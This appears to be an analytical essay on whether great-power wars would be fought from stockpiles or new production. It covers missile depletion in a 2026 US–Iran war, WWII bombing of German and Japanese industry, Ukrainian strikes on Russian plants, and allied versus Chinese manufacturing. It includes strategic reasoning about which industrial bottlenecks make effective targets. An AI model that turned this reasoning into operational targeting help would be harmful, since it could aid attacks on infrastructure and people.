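Here L is the number of ships lost, M is the number of accurate missiles fired at the fleet, B is the number of ships in the fleet, d is how many missiles each ship can stop, and h is how many hits it takes to disable a ship.

Suppose a destroyer can stop 12 missiles and survive one hit but not two. The enemy needs 14 missiles to disable it. If the same weapons are spread over 12 uncrewed vessels that can't stop any missiles and are each disabled by one hit, the enemy needs only 12, so spreading them out gains nothing in this example. A smaller attack of seven missiles would leave the destroyer unharmed but disable seven of the vessels. The result changes if the vessels are hard to find or travel with a destroyer that protects them. They also put no crew at risk.

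Some missions need a large ship whether or not anyone is aboard. Small craft can't carry a tank battalion, launch fighter aircraft or power the biggest air-defence radars. An uncrewed freighter would need as much steel and dock space as a crewed one. Other missions, such as boarding a suspicious ship or repairing damage far from port, need people. Uncrewed craft are also easy to seize without starting a fight, as when Iran briefly took American sail drones in 2022.

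CSIS recommends that the United States invest in smaller warships and uncrewed vessels alongside aircraft and land-based missiles. This makes sense for stopping an invasion fleet, because the craft only have to sink ships. Small boatyards could build many of them without large dry docks. But China's merchant yards could build simple vessels too, probably in much larger numbers. If navies came to depend on such vessels, China's lead in commercial shipbuilding would matter more in combat than it does now.

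## Would a great-power war be fought from stockpiles or from new production?

A country starts a war with the weapons it has stored, and its factories matter only if the war lasts long enough for their output to arrive. A simple formula gives the time before a stock runs out:

T = S / (u − p)

Here T is the time in days, S is the starting stock, u is the number of weapons used each day and p is the number that arrive from factories each day. If p is at least as large as u, the stock never runs out.

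Suppose an army has 1,000 missiles, uses 20 a day and receives two new ones each day. Its stock lasts 56 days. Doubling production would extend that to 63 days, while doubling the initial stock would extend it to 111. New production lines help only if they open before the stock runs out.

### What the war with Iran used up

The American air campaign against Iran in early 2026 lasted 39 days before a ceasefire. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* estimates how many missiles of seven important types American forces used. The size of the stocks is secret, so CSIS estimated it by adding up about 20 years of deliveries from budget documents and subtracting the missiles used in training, tests and earlier wars.

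The table shows four of the seven munitions. The figures for stocks and munitions used are CSIS estimates reported in Kyiv Independent's *War in Iran has used up half of US Patriot and THAAD* and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Munitions Used vs. Iran Will Take Years to Replace*. THAAD interceptors stop ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than Patriots do. Ships and submarines fire Tomahawks, and aircraft launch JASSMs.

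| Missile | Prewar stock | Used in 39 days | Days the stock would last at that rate | Back to prewar level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptor | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | 64–86 | mid-2029 |
| THAAD interceptor | 360 | 190–290 | 48–74 | end of 2029 |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | 3,100 | about 1,000 | about 121 | late 2030 |
| JASSM cruise missile | 4,400 | about 1,100 | about 156 | about mid-2027 |

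The fourth column leaves out new production, which would hardly change the figures. Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* puts Lockheed Martin's output at about 650 Patriots a year, or fewer than two a day. American forces used 27 to 37 a day. If they had received every new Patriot, the stock would have lasted 67 to 92 days, but about half of the output goes to other countries. Even at the 2,000 a year planned for 2030, the stock would last only 75 to 107 days. Matching the rate of use would take 10,000 to 13,000 a year.

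Missile use fell sharply after the opening days, however. By CSIS's count, Iran launched about 500 ballistic missiles and over 2,000 drones in four days, but after a week it was launching 90 percent fewer missiles and 83 percent fewer drones. American aircraft also destroyed much of Iran's air defence, so they could fly closer and replace JASSMs, which cost $2.6 million each, with guided bombs that carry the same payload for under $100,000. The Payne Institute, cited by Small Wars Journal, had estimated that THAAD and two kinds of Army ballistic missile would run out within a month at the opening rate, but the THAAD stock, at least, lasted longer.

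CSIS estimated that the United States had 759 to 827 Patriots left when fighting resumed in July (Stars and Stripes, 2026). By November it had used about two-thirds of its prewar Patriots and half of its THAADs, according to the CSIS review summarized in J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026). About a third of the Patriots therefore remained after nine months, although at the rate of the first 39 days, the stock would have run out in less than three months.

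The estimates are rough. By July, CSIS had raised its figure for the prewar stock of THAAD interceptors from 360 to 452. Al-Monitor's *Pentagon lacks unified plan to rebuild stockpiles drained by Iran war* (2026) mentions estimates that nearly 80 percent of the interceptors are gone, a figure that probably comes from the top of CSIS's older range.

Low stocks can restrict a government long before they run out. A shortage of interceptors reportedly persuaded Trump to call off a major attack on Iran in July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026), and the Pentagon moved weapons to the Middle East from Asia and Europe. Warships can't reload Tomahawks at sea, and the roughly 1,000 they fired may have been nearly all those in the region. S in the formula should therefore count only the weapons a force can reach in time.

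### Refilling the stock

CSIS estimates that a missile order now takes about 52 months from budget proposal to final delivery. The replacement dates in the table are probably too early, because they come from May, before the fighting resumed, and assume that Congress pays for the orders planned for 2027. On those estimates, stocks of the Navy's SM-3 and SM-6 interceptors should return to their prewar level in early 2029, while the Army's new Precision Strike Missiles would take only a few months to replace because there were so few to begin with.

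Even prewar stockpiles were too low for a war with China. CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* reports that two months before the war with Iran, the Army's chief of staff warned of an interceptor shortage that would last into 2030. CSIS's November review finds enough munitions to resume fighting Iran but expresses "great concern" about China.

The Pentagon has no overall munitions plan and no office in charge of rebuilding stocks, according to *DOD Munitions*, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Army expanded shell production without basing it on the Pentagon's total requirement, and the Pentagon doesn't regularly check its shared munitions database against the armed services' own records. The Pentagon is therefore unsure of S and has not tied p to the u it expects. Congress ordered the review before the war (CDR Salamander,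 2026, *GAO Looks at Munitions Shortfall*), so the war didn't create these problems. Pentagon officials largely agreed with GAO's recommendations (Lawrence, 2026, *The military lacks an 'overarching plan' to improve munition stockpiles*).

### Missiles in Taiwan war games

In nearly two dozen rounds of a CSIS war game about Taiwan, the United States typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks, or about 240 a day. The US stockpile at the time held more than 4,000 JASSMs and about 200 LRASMs, an anti-ship version, according to Defense Daily.

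The war with Iran left the United States with about 3,300 JASSMs and 2,100 Tomahawks. If every missile suited every target, they would last about 23 days at the pace of the war game. Recent production of both, roughly 700 a year, would add about four hours' supply during that time.

The United States, Taiwan and Japan still defeated the invasion in most rounds. Trench Art attributes this to about 150 American bombers, which flew from the United States around the clock and fired JASSMs. An invader that loses its ships can fail before the defender's missiles run out. But the JASSM is designed mainly for targets on land. If it performed badly against ships, the defenders would depend mainly on their much smaller stock of anti-ship missiles. The Washington Free Beacon's *In a War Against China, the US Runs Out of Missiles* reports that a war game by a House of Representatives committee used those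 up in three to seven days.

Interceptors could run out just as quickly. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wants more spending on interceptors, calculates that they would last only a few days if China fired even a fraction of its missiles at American bases. It estimates that the US needs at least 7,000 Patriots and has about 1,500, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. No Longer Has Enough Interceptors to Deter China*. The 7,000 figure is optimistic because it assumes that American strikes prevent half of China's ballistic missile launches. The current stock may also be smaller than 1,500, since CSIS's July estimate was lower.

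Real commanders would probably ration their missiles more than players in a war game do. The US Navy used fewer expensive interceptors against the Houthis as its crews learned to shoot down drones with cheaper weapons. But rationing lets some targets survive and some incoming missiles get through.

### A short war or a long one?

People who expect a short war over Taiwan can point out that China would need ships to invade and that neither side could replace lost warships for years. The first few weeks might decide the war, and nuclear weapons would give both governments a reason to stop fighting at that point. If so, spending on stockpiles near Taiwan would do far more good than spending on factories.

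Losing a fleet would not force a great power to make peace. After a failed invasion of Taiwan, China could blockade the island, rebuild its fleet and try again. The country with more factories would gain strength every month.

In 1914 most governments expected a short war. French plans provided for 13,600 shells a day for the army's main field gun. By September the government was asking industry for 100,000 a day, a rate that factories did not reach until well into 1915. Germany and Britain ran short as well, so neither side could fully exploit the other's shortage, and the stalemate in the trenches gave factories time to expand.

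Russia also planned for a quick victory in 2022. Mark Cancian of CSIS said the war in Ukraine showed American planners that wars could drag on and use up deep stocks (Finley, 2026, *U.S. will need years to replenish stockpiles of advanced weapons*). Shells from other countries' stocks kept Ukraine fighting while it built a drone industry, and without those shells it would probably not have lasted long enough to use the drones.

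Some great-power wars are short, as when Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks in 1866. The wars that began in 1914 and 2022 became long because the first offensive failed and neither side gave in, and nobody can be sure in advance whether that will happen. A country needs a stockpile whether the war is short or long, because if it loses its air defences in the first week, it may never get to use its factories.

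Analysts also disagree about whether low stocks make war more likely. A Brookings commentary argues that they won't undercut deterrence of China. One reason, according to Park, is that China's forces know they lack recent combat experience. This is weak protection against a long war, since China's forces would gain experience while the United States ran out of missiles.

### If output doubled every six months

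Automation could make production grow much faster than it does now, but fast growth helps little if output starts far below the rate of use. If Patriot output began at 650 a year and doubled every six months from the first day of the war, the stock would last 67 to 93 days at the rates of use in the first 39 days against Iran. That is at most about a day longer than with steady production. Output would take about two years to catch up with use, and the United States would need a stock of 12,800 to 20,000 Patriots to last until then.

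More generally, if output starts at a fraction r of daily use and doubles every d days, it catches up after d × log₂(1/r) days. The stock needed to last that long, measured in days of use, is:

d × log₂(1/r) − (d / ln 2) × (1 − r)

The table uses a doubling time of six months. The last column adds a six-month delay before growth begins, to allow for building and equipping factories.

| Output at the start, as a share of use | Time for output to catch up | Stock needed, in days of use | Stock needed with a six-month delay |
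|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 6 months | 51 | 142 |
| A quarter | 12 months | 168 | 304 |
| A tenth | 20 months | 369 | 534 |

A 51-day stock would run out after 102 days if output stayed at half of use, but it would never run out if output doubled every six months from that level. At Binder's pace of one doubling a year, the times and stocks in the second and third columns would be twice as large.

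Idle capacity is valuable because using it raises output immediately. If one-shift factories ran day and night, with robots working the extra shifts and enough parts available, output could rise from 10% of the rate of use to 40%. This would cut the stockpile needed from 369 days' supply to 83.

The calculation assumes that the defender uses interceptors at a constant rate. If the enemy's output of drones and missiles also doubled every six months, the defender's need for interceptors would double as well, and its output might never catch up.

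### Stored drones go out of date

Missiles stay useful for a long time. CSIS assumes a shelf life of 20 years, and around a thousand of the Patriots in its prewar estimate are older models. Small drones can lose much of their usefulness within months as the enemy learns to jam or catch them.

Suppose a stock of a million drones, at $2,000 each, loses half its military value every six months. Keeping it at full value would take almost 1.4 million new drones a year and cost about $2.8 billion, more than the whole stock is worth. Small Wars Journal gives a price of $3.9 million per Patriot missile. At that price, the prewar Patriot stock would cost about $9 billion to buy, and replacing a twentieth of it each year would cost about $450 million.

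The six-month figure is a guess. An army could slow the loss by storing the parts that change least and installing the latest radios and software just before use. Old drones could still serve as decoys or make the enemy waste interceptors.

Drones for a war in the Pacific may also become obsolete more slowly than those in Ukraine. First-person-view drones reach only about 20 miles, so most would be of little use there. The American LUCAS, a $35,000 copy of Iran's Shahed, flies roughly 500 miles with a 40-pound warhead. Both the United States and Russia have copied the Shahed, which suggests its basic design has remained useful. American forces used some LUCAS drones against Iran but had too few to match Iran's salvos.

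### Paying for stocks and idle factories

The 12,800 Patriots in the lower estimate would cost about $50 billion, more than half of the $95 billion the Pentagon requested for all munitions in 2027, according to Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. Replacing them every 20 years would cost about $2.5 billion a year, excluding bunkers, guards and inspections.

Spare factories look much cheaper than stockpiles. Lockheed Martin says it is investing $9 billion through 2030 to increase production of several munitions. But an idle factory can't help stop missiles in the first week of a war, and the enemy may attack it later. Its suppliers also need spare capacity, which they have no reason to keep unless the government pays for it.

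One compromise is to store the parts that take longest to make. A reserve of finished rocket motors and seekers would cost less than complete missiles and let an assembly line speed up without waiting for suppliers. This suits interceptors, whose designs change slowly. For small drones, idle production lines are a better investment than large stocks, provided the government keeps ordering enough of each new design to maintain the factories' ability to build them.

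## Could automated factories survive attack?

A country that can't outproduce its rival can try to destroy the rival's factories. The Allies dropped about 1.4 million tons of bombs on Germany, yet German arms output rose until mid-1944. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a government inquiry, inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas to find out what the bombing had achieved.

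### Ball bearings, oil and railways

In 1943 about half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around Schweinfurt, in Bavaria. On 17 August the Americans attacked the plants with 200 bombers and lost 36. Output in September was 35 percent of its level before the raid. On 14 October the Americans attacked again with 228 bombers. They lost 62, and another 138 came back damaged. They could not sustain such losses, so they did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

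Germany used the time to disperse its bearing industry. Meanwhile, it drew on large stocks and redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearing. The raids had also damaged buildings more than the machine tools inside them. The Survey found no evidence that the raids measurably reduced essential war production.

| Target | Before the main attacks | After attack | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweinfurt ball bearings | 100% | 35% in September 1943 | complete by autumn 1944 |
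| Me 109 fighters | 725 a month | 357 in December 1943 | total fighter output peaked in September 1944 |
| Fuel from synthetic oil plants | 316,000 tons a month | 17,000 tons in September 1944 | slight |
| Railway freight | 900,000 wagons a week | 214,000 in early March 1945 | brief, in November 1944 |

Attacks on fuel worked better, mainly because the bombers kept coming back. Leuna, the largest synthetic oil plant, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid in May 1944. Bombers dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on it in 22 attacks to hold its average output to 9 percent of capacity for the rest of the war. Germany put as many as 350,000 men to work repairing, dispersing and burying its oil plants.

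The damage to the oil plants spread to other industries. These plants also made most of Germany's nitrogen, and without it explosives ran so short that factories padded shells with rock salt. In early 1945 the German army massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula but had no fuel to move them.

The Survey called the attack on transport the decisive blow. German industry ran on coal carried by trains and barges, and by March 1945 some railway divisions had less than a day's supply for their own locomotives. Mierzejewski (2007), in *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945*, also describes the railway as central to Speer's arms production system.

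Germany absorbed the earlier raids partly because its single-shift factories had idle machines to replace the ones they lost. An automated factory that already runs day and night cannot make up for lost machines by adding shifts.

### The Ruhr and the blockade of Japan

The Survey judged that British raids on cities had little effect on total war production before the autumn of 1944. Tooze disagrees about the spring of 1943, when the Royal Air Force concentrated on the Ruhr, Germany's main source of coal and steel. According to HistoryNet's summary of his argument, the raids left Germany 400,000 tons of steel a month short, and factories all over the country ran out of components. WW2Today's *Bomber Command* says Germany had to cut ammunition production. Britain lost 640 bombers in the battle.

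The arms index fits this account. In *The Wages of Destruction*, Tooze shows that the index did not rise in any sustained way between July 1943 and February 1944, when it stood at 230, and then jumped to 330 by July 1944. The British had moved on to bombing Hamburg and Berlin long before the jump. Tooze told the historian Laurence Rees that the switch to Berlin was a major strategic mistake.

The Survey puts the loss of Ruhr steel in 1943 at only about 10 percent. It may have missed part of the effect, because comparing output before and after the bombing doesn't show growth that the bombing prevented. Tooze also criticizes its interviewers for believing Karl Otto Saur, a senior official in Speer's ministry who had a reputation to protect. But the index is flawed, and Germany suffered setbacks on every front in July 1943, so bombing may not explain the whole pause. If Tooze is mostly right,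 raids on basic materials could seriously harm an automated industry, whose main advantage would be its growth.

In World War II, a blockade cut off Japan's imports before bombing disabled its factories. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimates that the blockade alone would have cut Japanese war production to 40 to 50 percent below its 1944 peak by August 1945. By the time bombers burned Japan's refineries, there was no oil left to refine. In July 1945, plants damaged by bombs were producing 27 percent of their peak output, and undamaged plants were producing only 54 percent.

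Japan also dispersed its factories too late. It began moving its aircraft engine plants only after the raids started. The tunnels, roads and power lines for the new sites weren't ready, and engine output collapsed.

### Russia and Ukraine

Ukraine has followed the oil strategy. Re:Russia's *The Second Theatre of War* (2026) counts 157 successful strikes on Russian oil facilities in 2025 and 68 in the first five months of 2026. Attacks on ports in March and April reduced oil exports for about three weeks, and exports recovered within days of the last strike. Refineries have taken longer to recover, and in May 2026 Russia refined 13 percent less oil than a year earlier.

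Strikes on drone factories have achieved less. Ukraine hit an important plant in Taganrog in January, but Aris (2026) reported in *Ukraine destroys key Russian drone factory* that output at the larger Alabuga site was still expanding. Ukrainian intelligence said in May 2025 that Russia was making about 300 Shaheds a day and aiming for 500. Re:Russia has collected later estimates of 220 to 250 a day, including decoys. The strikes may have held production down, or the first estimate may have been too high.

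Explosives production is more concentrated. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service says one plant, at Berezniki in the Urals, is the only Russian maker of an acid mixture used for nitrocellulose. Ukrainian drones hit it on 11 September 2026, and employees said explosions had halted production, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones strike Russian chemical plant that produces materials used in explosives* (2026). It is unclear how long the stoppage lasted. EuroChem owns the main alternative source of nitric acid, and its founder had already said in the spring that strikes were significantly affecting Russia's nitrogen fertilizer industry (LB.ua's *Why strikes on Russian nitrogen plants matter more* (2026)).

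The campaign has since intensified. *Beyond refineries, Ukraine targets Russia’s explosives and missile-fuel chain* (Katola, 2026) describes a reported attack on a gunpowder plant in Tambov region as the fourth on such a site since 20 November. On 4 December, Ukraine struck the Sverdlov explosives plant in Dzerzhinsk. Ukraine's General Staff reported explosions and a fire but had not yet assessed the damage, according to *Ukraine strikes one of Russia’s largest explosives manufacturers* (James, 2026). *One Russian plant makes explosives no other factory in the country does* (Zoria, 2026) reports that this was at least the third attack on the plant in 2026, so the earlier attacks probably did not close it.

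Factories are hard to destroy with drones partly because the warheads are small. Ukraine's improved Liutyi drone carries up to 75 kilograms of explosive, enough to start a fire in a refinery but often too little to destroy heavy machinery. Kremniy El, which makes electronics for Russian missiles, was probably not wrecked until Ukraine hit it with Storm Shadow cruise missiles in March 2026.

Russia has had even more trouble stopping Ukraine's drone makers. Production is spread over many small firms and workshops, and total output has grown every year despite Russian strikes. Ukraine keeps most of its losses secret, so it is hard to say how quickly a damaged workshop reopens, but when one closes, others can make similar drones. The workshops still depend on a shared power grid, and Re:Russia expected Russia's next winter campaign against Ukrainian energy to be more dangerous than its summer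 ground offensive.

### Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran's arms industry more thoroughly than Ukraine has attacked Russia's. Between 2024 and 2026 they targeted more than 40 ballistic missile sites, almost 20 cruise missile sites and more than 20 drone sites, according to *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (Lamson, 2026). They concentrated on bottlenecks such as propulsion and guidance. After strikes damaged four propellant plants, experts quoted in *Iran's Missile Infrastructure Severely Strained After Weeks of Strikes* (Ley, 2026) expected production of short- and medium-range missiles to stop.

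By November, about seven months after the main campaign ended, Iran was making up to 50 ballistic missiles a month, roughly half its prewar rate, according to a Western official cited in *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026). Its largest missile plants were still out of action, and it was using stockpiled and imported parts. Lamson likewise distinguishes between assembling missiles from finished components, which Iran might do for hundreds or even thousands of missiles, and rebuilding the industry that makes those components.

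A US official cited by The Jerusalem Post thought Iran could fully restore its drone attack capability in as little as six months, and said Iran had recovered faster than every American estimate. In May, The Algemeiner (2026) reported assessments that missile production would take about a year to recover, with Iran relying increasingly on improvised and underground workshops. According to Real Clear Defense (2026), analysts had also had to revise their estimates of the damage from strikes in October 2024 and June 2025 because Iran rebuilt.

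For Iran's arms industry, imports may now matter more than repairs. CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution* finds that the industry depends on foreign materials and manufacturing equipment. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Can Iran Rebuild its Military Arsenal?* reports CSIS's finding that blocked ports would delay most other rebuilding.

### What automation would change

Factories run by robots would avoid some of the production losses that air raids cause even when the bombs hit nothing. In 1943, the Ruhr's steelworks lost more production to air-raid alerts than to the bombs themselves, because workers had to take shelter. In Japan, the share of working hours lost to absence, illness, alerts and idleness rose from 20 percent in 1944 to over 40 percent in July 1945. Robots don't need shelters, homes or food, and they could start repairs during a raid.

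Factories without workers could also be built underground more easily, since they would need fewer exits and less fresh air. They would still need cooling, deliveries and a lot of digging. Germany never managed to move a substantial part of its war production underground, and transport failures often stopped work at its underground plants.

Another option is to divide production among hundreds of small cells. If an attack destroyed one cell, AI could send that cell's designs, machine settings and work schedule to the others within minutes. But the lost machine tools would still need replacing, and more cells mean more trucks carrying parts between them.

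Automated factories' most obvious weakness would be their power supply. Allied planners never targeted Germany's grid because they thought it could reroute electricity around any damage. The Survey found that they were wrong and that destroying 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40 percent of Germany's generating capacity. Ukraine has attacked Russia's grid repeatedly. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *New analysis reveals scale of Ukrainian attacks on Russian industrial capacity* (2026) counts about 1,000 strikes on power lines, substations and power plants, out of some 3,400 on Russian industry since the invasion. Russia's arms factories have kept working, so even a thousand strikes may not black out a large country.

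Computing might be easier to protect than electricity. Binder estimates that one server can replace more than a hundred workers. At that rate, a plant doing the work of 10,000 people would need fewer than 100 servers, which would use about a megawatt and could sit in the plant's basement. If the estimate is 100 times too high, the same plant would need a large data centre, which would be hard to hide or bury.

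Factories that make chips, reducers and precision bearings could become targets, as Schweinfurt's ball-bearing factories did in the Second World War. A country can store these parts, as Germany stored bearings, but a fast-growing industry would use up its stock faster each year.

Automated factories could be attacked through their software, a risk that German factories never faced. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges by changing their speed while control-room screens showed normal readings. A similar attack could make thousands of identical robots damage their own machines, with few people around to hear that something was wrong. Varying the software would limit the damage, as it would for drone fleets, but improvements would take longer to copy between plants.

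### Growth against damage

If industrial capacity doubles in a year, it grows by about 6 percent a month. To stop the growth, attackers must destroy a share s of capacity each month such that:

(1 + g)(1 − s) = 1

Here g is the monthly growth rate. The required share is g / (1 + g), slightly less than the growth rate itself.

| Doubling time | Monthly growth | Capacity attackers must destroy each month |
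|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| 12 months | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| 24 months | 2.9% | 2.8% |

Suppose a country has 1,000 identical plants and doubles their number every year. If an enemy destroys 56 a month, the number stays roughly constant. If it destroys 40 a month, the country will have about 5,300 plants after four years, and at 60 a month it will have none. Small differences in the early strikes therefore make a large difference to how many plants remain later, at least if the number of strikes per month stays fixed. An enemy whose own weapons output also doubled every year could keep up.

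The calculation assumes that destroyed plants never reopen. If repairs take three months and attackers hit 5.6 percent of plants each month, about 17 percent will be out of action at any time. Growth then slows to about 4.9 percent a month, so capacity doubles every 14 months instead of every 12. To stop growth with temporary damage, attackers would have to keep nearly all capacity shut down, as the Allies did at Leuna.

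Ukraine's campaign is well short of this pace. A 13 percent fall in refining over a year is a net loss of about 1 percent a month. A single attack that destroyed half of an industry that doubles every year would set it back one year, and one that destroyed 90 percent would set it back 3.3 years, provided the surviving plants could make everything needed to rebuild.

Attackers could do better by targeting bottlenecks. If every plant depended on one type of reducer and had no stocks or substitutes, destroying 5.6 percent of reducer capacity a month would have the same effect as destroying that share of the whole economy.

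### Reaching China or the United States

The United States and China are the two largest industrial powers, and distance protects American factories better than Chinese ones. Shanghai is about 800 kilometres from American bases on Okinawa, while Chicago is more than 11,000 kilometres from Shanghai. China could reach American factories with submarines, cyber attacks or saboteurs, but it would struggle to sustain a bombing campaign. The United States could strike China's coastal industry from its bases in Japan if the Japanese government allowed it and the bases survived.

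Distance protects targets less than it used to. In the first half of 2025, two of Ukraine's 32 successful strikes (6 percent) hit targets more than 900 kilometres away. In the first five months of 2026, 45 percent did. In June 2025, Ukrainian agents also used drones smuggled into Russia in trucks to attack an airbase in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

The number of weapons is a tighter limit on an attacker. The roughly 5,400 JASSM and Tomahawk missiles that the United States had left after the first 39 days of its war with Iran carry about 2,400 tonnes of warheads. The Allies dropped 12,000 tons of bombs on Schweinfurt alone, though on average only a fifth of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their target. Modern missiles are far more accurate, so the stock could wreck many vital plants, but not the hundreds of thousands of factories in China. The same missiles would also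 be needed against an invasion fleet.

Air defences once inflicted losses too heavy for an attacker to sustain a bombing campaign against factories. At the loss rate of the second Schweinfurt raid, a bomber force would shrink by more than 70 percent in four missions. One-way drones are not meant to return, so the attacker only needs enough of them to reach their targets. On 17 May 2026, a wave of about 160 drones got through the layered defences around Moscow and hit several targets.

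Nuclear weapons could deter an attack that air defences can't stop. Ukraine has tested the limits of nuclear deterrence more than anyone else. In February 2026 it struck the Votkinsk plant, which makes parts for Russia's Yars nuclear missiles, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But one strike with limited damage is weak evidence of what China or the United States would do if an enemy were destroying its whole industry.

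### Striking before output grows

Attacking early is easier than waiting. If a country has 1,000 plants and doubles that number every year, an attacker must destroy 56 a month to keep the total from growing. If the attacker waits a year, it must destroy 112 a month, and the country will also have more interceptors by then.

Israel has already acted on similar reasoning. Parkin recounts in *Always Be Casting* that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu justified the June 2025 attack on Iran partly by a forecast that Iran would have 20,000 missiles able to reach Israel by 2031. But Iran rebuilt, and Israel attacked again, with the United States, eight months later.

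Data centres might become targets before factories do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to threaten or sabotage an AI project that could give one state dominance, starting with cyber attacks and moving to bombing its data centres if necessary. They hope the threat will persuade states to hold back. A state could also respond by hiding its projects, which would make its rivals more suspicious.

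A government that attacks before an industrial explosion starts has to rely on a forecast. The important plants may still look like ordinary makers of cars, machine tools and motors, and governments have misjudged how fast rivals would arm even when the factories were easy to see. Bombing the plants would start a war that might otherwise never happen. If the rival had nuclear weapons, the attacker would immediately risk losing its own cities to avoid an uncertain disadvantage some years later. Sabotage carries less risk of retaliation, so it is the more likely form of early attack, but it would tend to do less lasting damage.

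## Could allies together match China's manufacturing?

American factories produce about 60 percent as much value as Chinese ones. Adding allied factories can bring the total above China's, by a margin that depends on which countries join. The totals in the table are sums of World Bank figures for 2024 compiled by the software company Cargoson.

| Coalition | Manufacturing value added | Compared with China |
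|---|---|---|
| United States alone | $2.9 trillion | 0.6 |
| with Japan, South Korea and Australia | $4.3 trillion | 0.9 |
| with the European Union and Britain as well | $7.3 trillion | 1.6 |
| with India and Mexico as well | $8.2 trillion | 1.8 |

These figures leave out Canada and Taiwan, which would add about 0.1 to the widest coalition's ratio. The second row may be the most realistic for a war in the Pacific, because European governments might only send supplies and India is not a treaty ally of the United States.

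China's share is also uncertain. The World Bank puts it at 28 percent of world manufacturing, but *Production Patterns of Knowledge- and Technology-Intensive Industries*, from the American government statistics agency NCSES, puts it at 34 percent. The higher figure would cut the widest coalition's lead to about 1.5 to 1, even with Canada and Taiwan included.

Adjusting for local prices could shrink the lead further. Rush Doshi, a former White House adviser on China, told the podcast ChinaTalk that such a coalition has about three times China's GDP at market exchange rates but only twice as much after this adjustment. The same adjustment would reduce a manufacturing lead of 1.5 to 1 to about 1 to 1. That probably overstates the effect, since factory goods are traded between countries and their prices differ less than those of haircuts or rent.

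### Strong in aircraft, weak in motors and batteries

The next table shows what the coalition's factories make. It uses NCSES figures for the United States, Japan, Germany, South Korea, Italy, Britain, France and Canada.

| Industry, share of world value added in 2024 | Eight allies | China |
|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | 35% | 34% |
| Aircraft and spacecraft | 76% | 10% |
| Weapons and ammunition | 45% | 11% |
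| Motor vehicles | 44% | 32% |
| Machinery | 41% | 36% |
| Electrical equipment | 27% | 55% |

The allies' lead in weapons is probably smaller than it looks, because Chinese arms are cheaper and China publishes little about its arms plants. The allies are weakest in electrical equipment, the industry that matters most for cheap drones and robots because it makes their motors and batteries.

The allies' position in chips depends on Taiwan. The United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make 60 percent of the world's chips and other electronic components by value, and China makes 30 percent. Without Taiwan, the allied share falls to about 38 percent. China still has to import chipmaking equipment, according to CSIS's *Measuring China's Manufacturing Might*. This gives the allies an advantage they would keep even if they lost Taiwan's factories.

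No coalition could match China's purchases of industrial robots, since China installed more in 2025 than all other countries together. The allies do better at making robots. Foreign brands still have almost half of the Chinese market, so they may account for up to two-thirds of world sales. But some of these companies build robots in China, and the German robot maker Kuka has had a Chinese owner since 2016. The allies also make almost no humanoid robots.

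### Why the totals don't simply add up

Allies often run separate production lines for similar weapons. Suppose ten countries each build 1,000 missiles of their own design, and labour per missile falls by 20 percent with each doubling of the number built. If they shared one design and one line, the 10,000th missile would take a little less than half the labour of the 1,000th. But an enemy could stop all production by destroying that line. Several plants making the same design would be safer, and AI could copy improvements from each plant to the others.

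Weapons built to common standards aren't always interchangeable. NATO armies all use 155 mm shells, but shells from different makers can fly slightly differently, so armies have to test each type in their guns and load the right firing data.

The allies also depend on many of the same Chinese suppliers. Urbanski writes in a RUSI commentary that more than 80,000 components in some 1,900 American weapons systems depend on minerals under China's control. Adding a partner that buys its magnets from China would give the coalition more factories without increasing its supply of magnets.

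### The argument for allied scale

Kurt Campbell, a former deputy secretary of state, and Doshi argue for what they call "allied scale" in a 2025 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. They argue that the United States is now in the position Britain was in around 1900. Britain industrialized first, but larger countries copied its methods, and its share of world manufacturing halved between 1870 and 1910. The United States can't grow to China's size, so it would have to combine its industry with that of its allies.

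To match China's manufacturing, allies would have to do more than buy each other's weapons. The proposals in Doshi's *Balancing a Bigger China* include Japanese and South Korean investment in American shipyards, more Taiwanese chip plants in the United States, and a shared tariff wall against Chinese goods. The United States would share more of its best military technology in return. Doshi also wants allies to help one another directly, for example through South Korean arms sales to Europe.

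Doshi concedes that the coalition's advantage is still "entirely theoretical", according to Stanford FSI's *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale*. The Libertarian Institute's *Manufacturing a Menace* (2025) rejects the premise, calling the essay a polished version of an old alarmist story about foreign threats.

Two officers writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point reach a similar conclusion by looking at military logistics. They use the political scientist Michael Horowitz's theory that a state can adopt a new way of fighting only if it has enough money and a flexible enough organization. When the cost is too high, the state has reason to look for partners. For the United States, the cost of fighting with masses of drones includes shipping them across an ocean while under attack.

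The officers therefore want allies near the likely battlefield to make drones, decoys and ships. Troops could also tell nearby factories sooner what had stopped working. But the officers admit that America's Pacific allies lack a strong drone industry, and that relying on allies could give them leverage over American policy.

### How co-production works

Building an American weapon abroad usually involves these steps:

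1. **Licence.** The US State Department approves an agreement that sets out what the partner may make and where it may sell it.
2. **Technology transfer.** The American company supplies drawings, machine settings and test equipment, and trains the partner's engineers. It may keep the most sensitive parts to itself and ship them as sealed units.
3. **Workshare.** The governments and companies decide which country makes which parts. Governments often insist on jobs at home, even if another country could do the work for less.
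4. **Certification.** The partner builds trial examples and tests them. Inspectors then check later batches, because a new plant can make faulty parts from correct drawings.
5. **Re-export.** The partner needs American permission again before it can pass the weapon to a third country.

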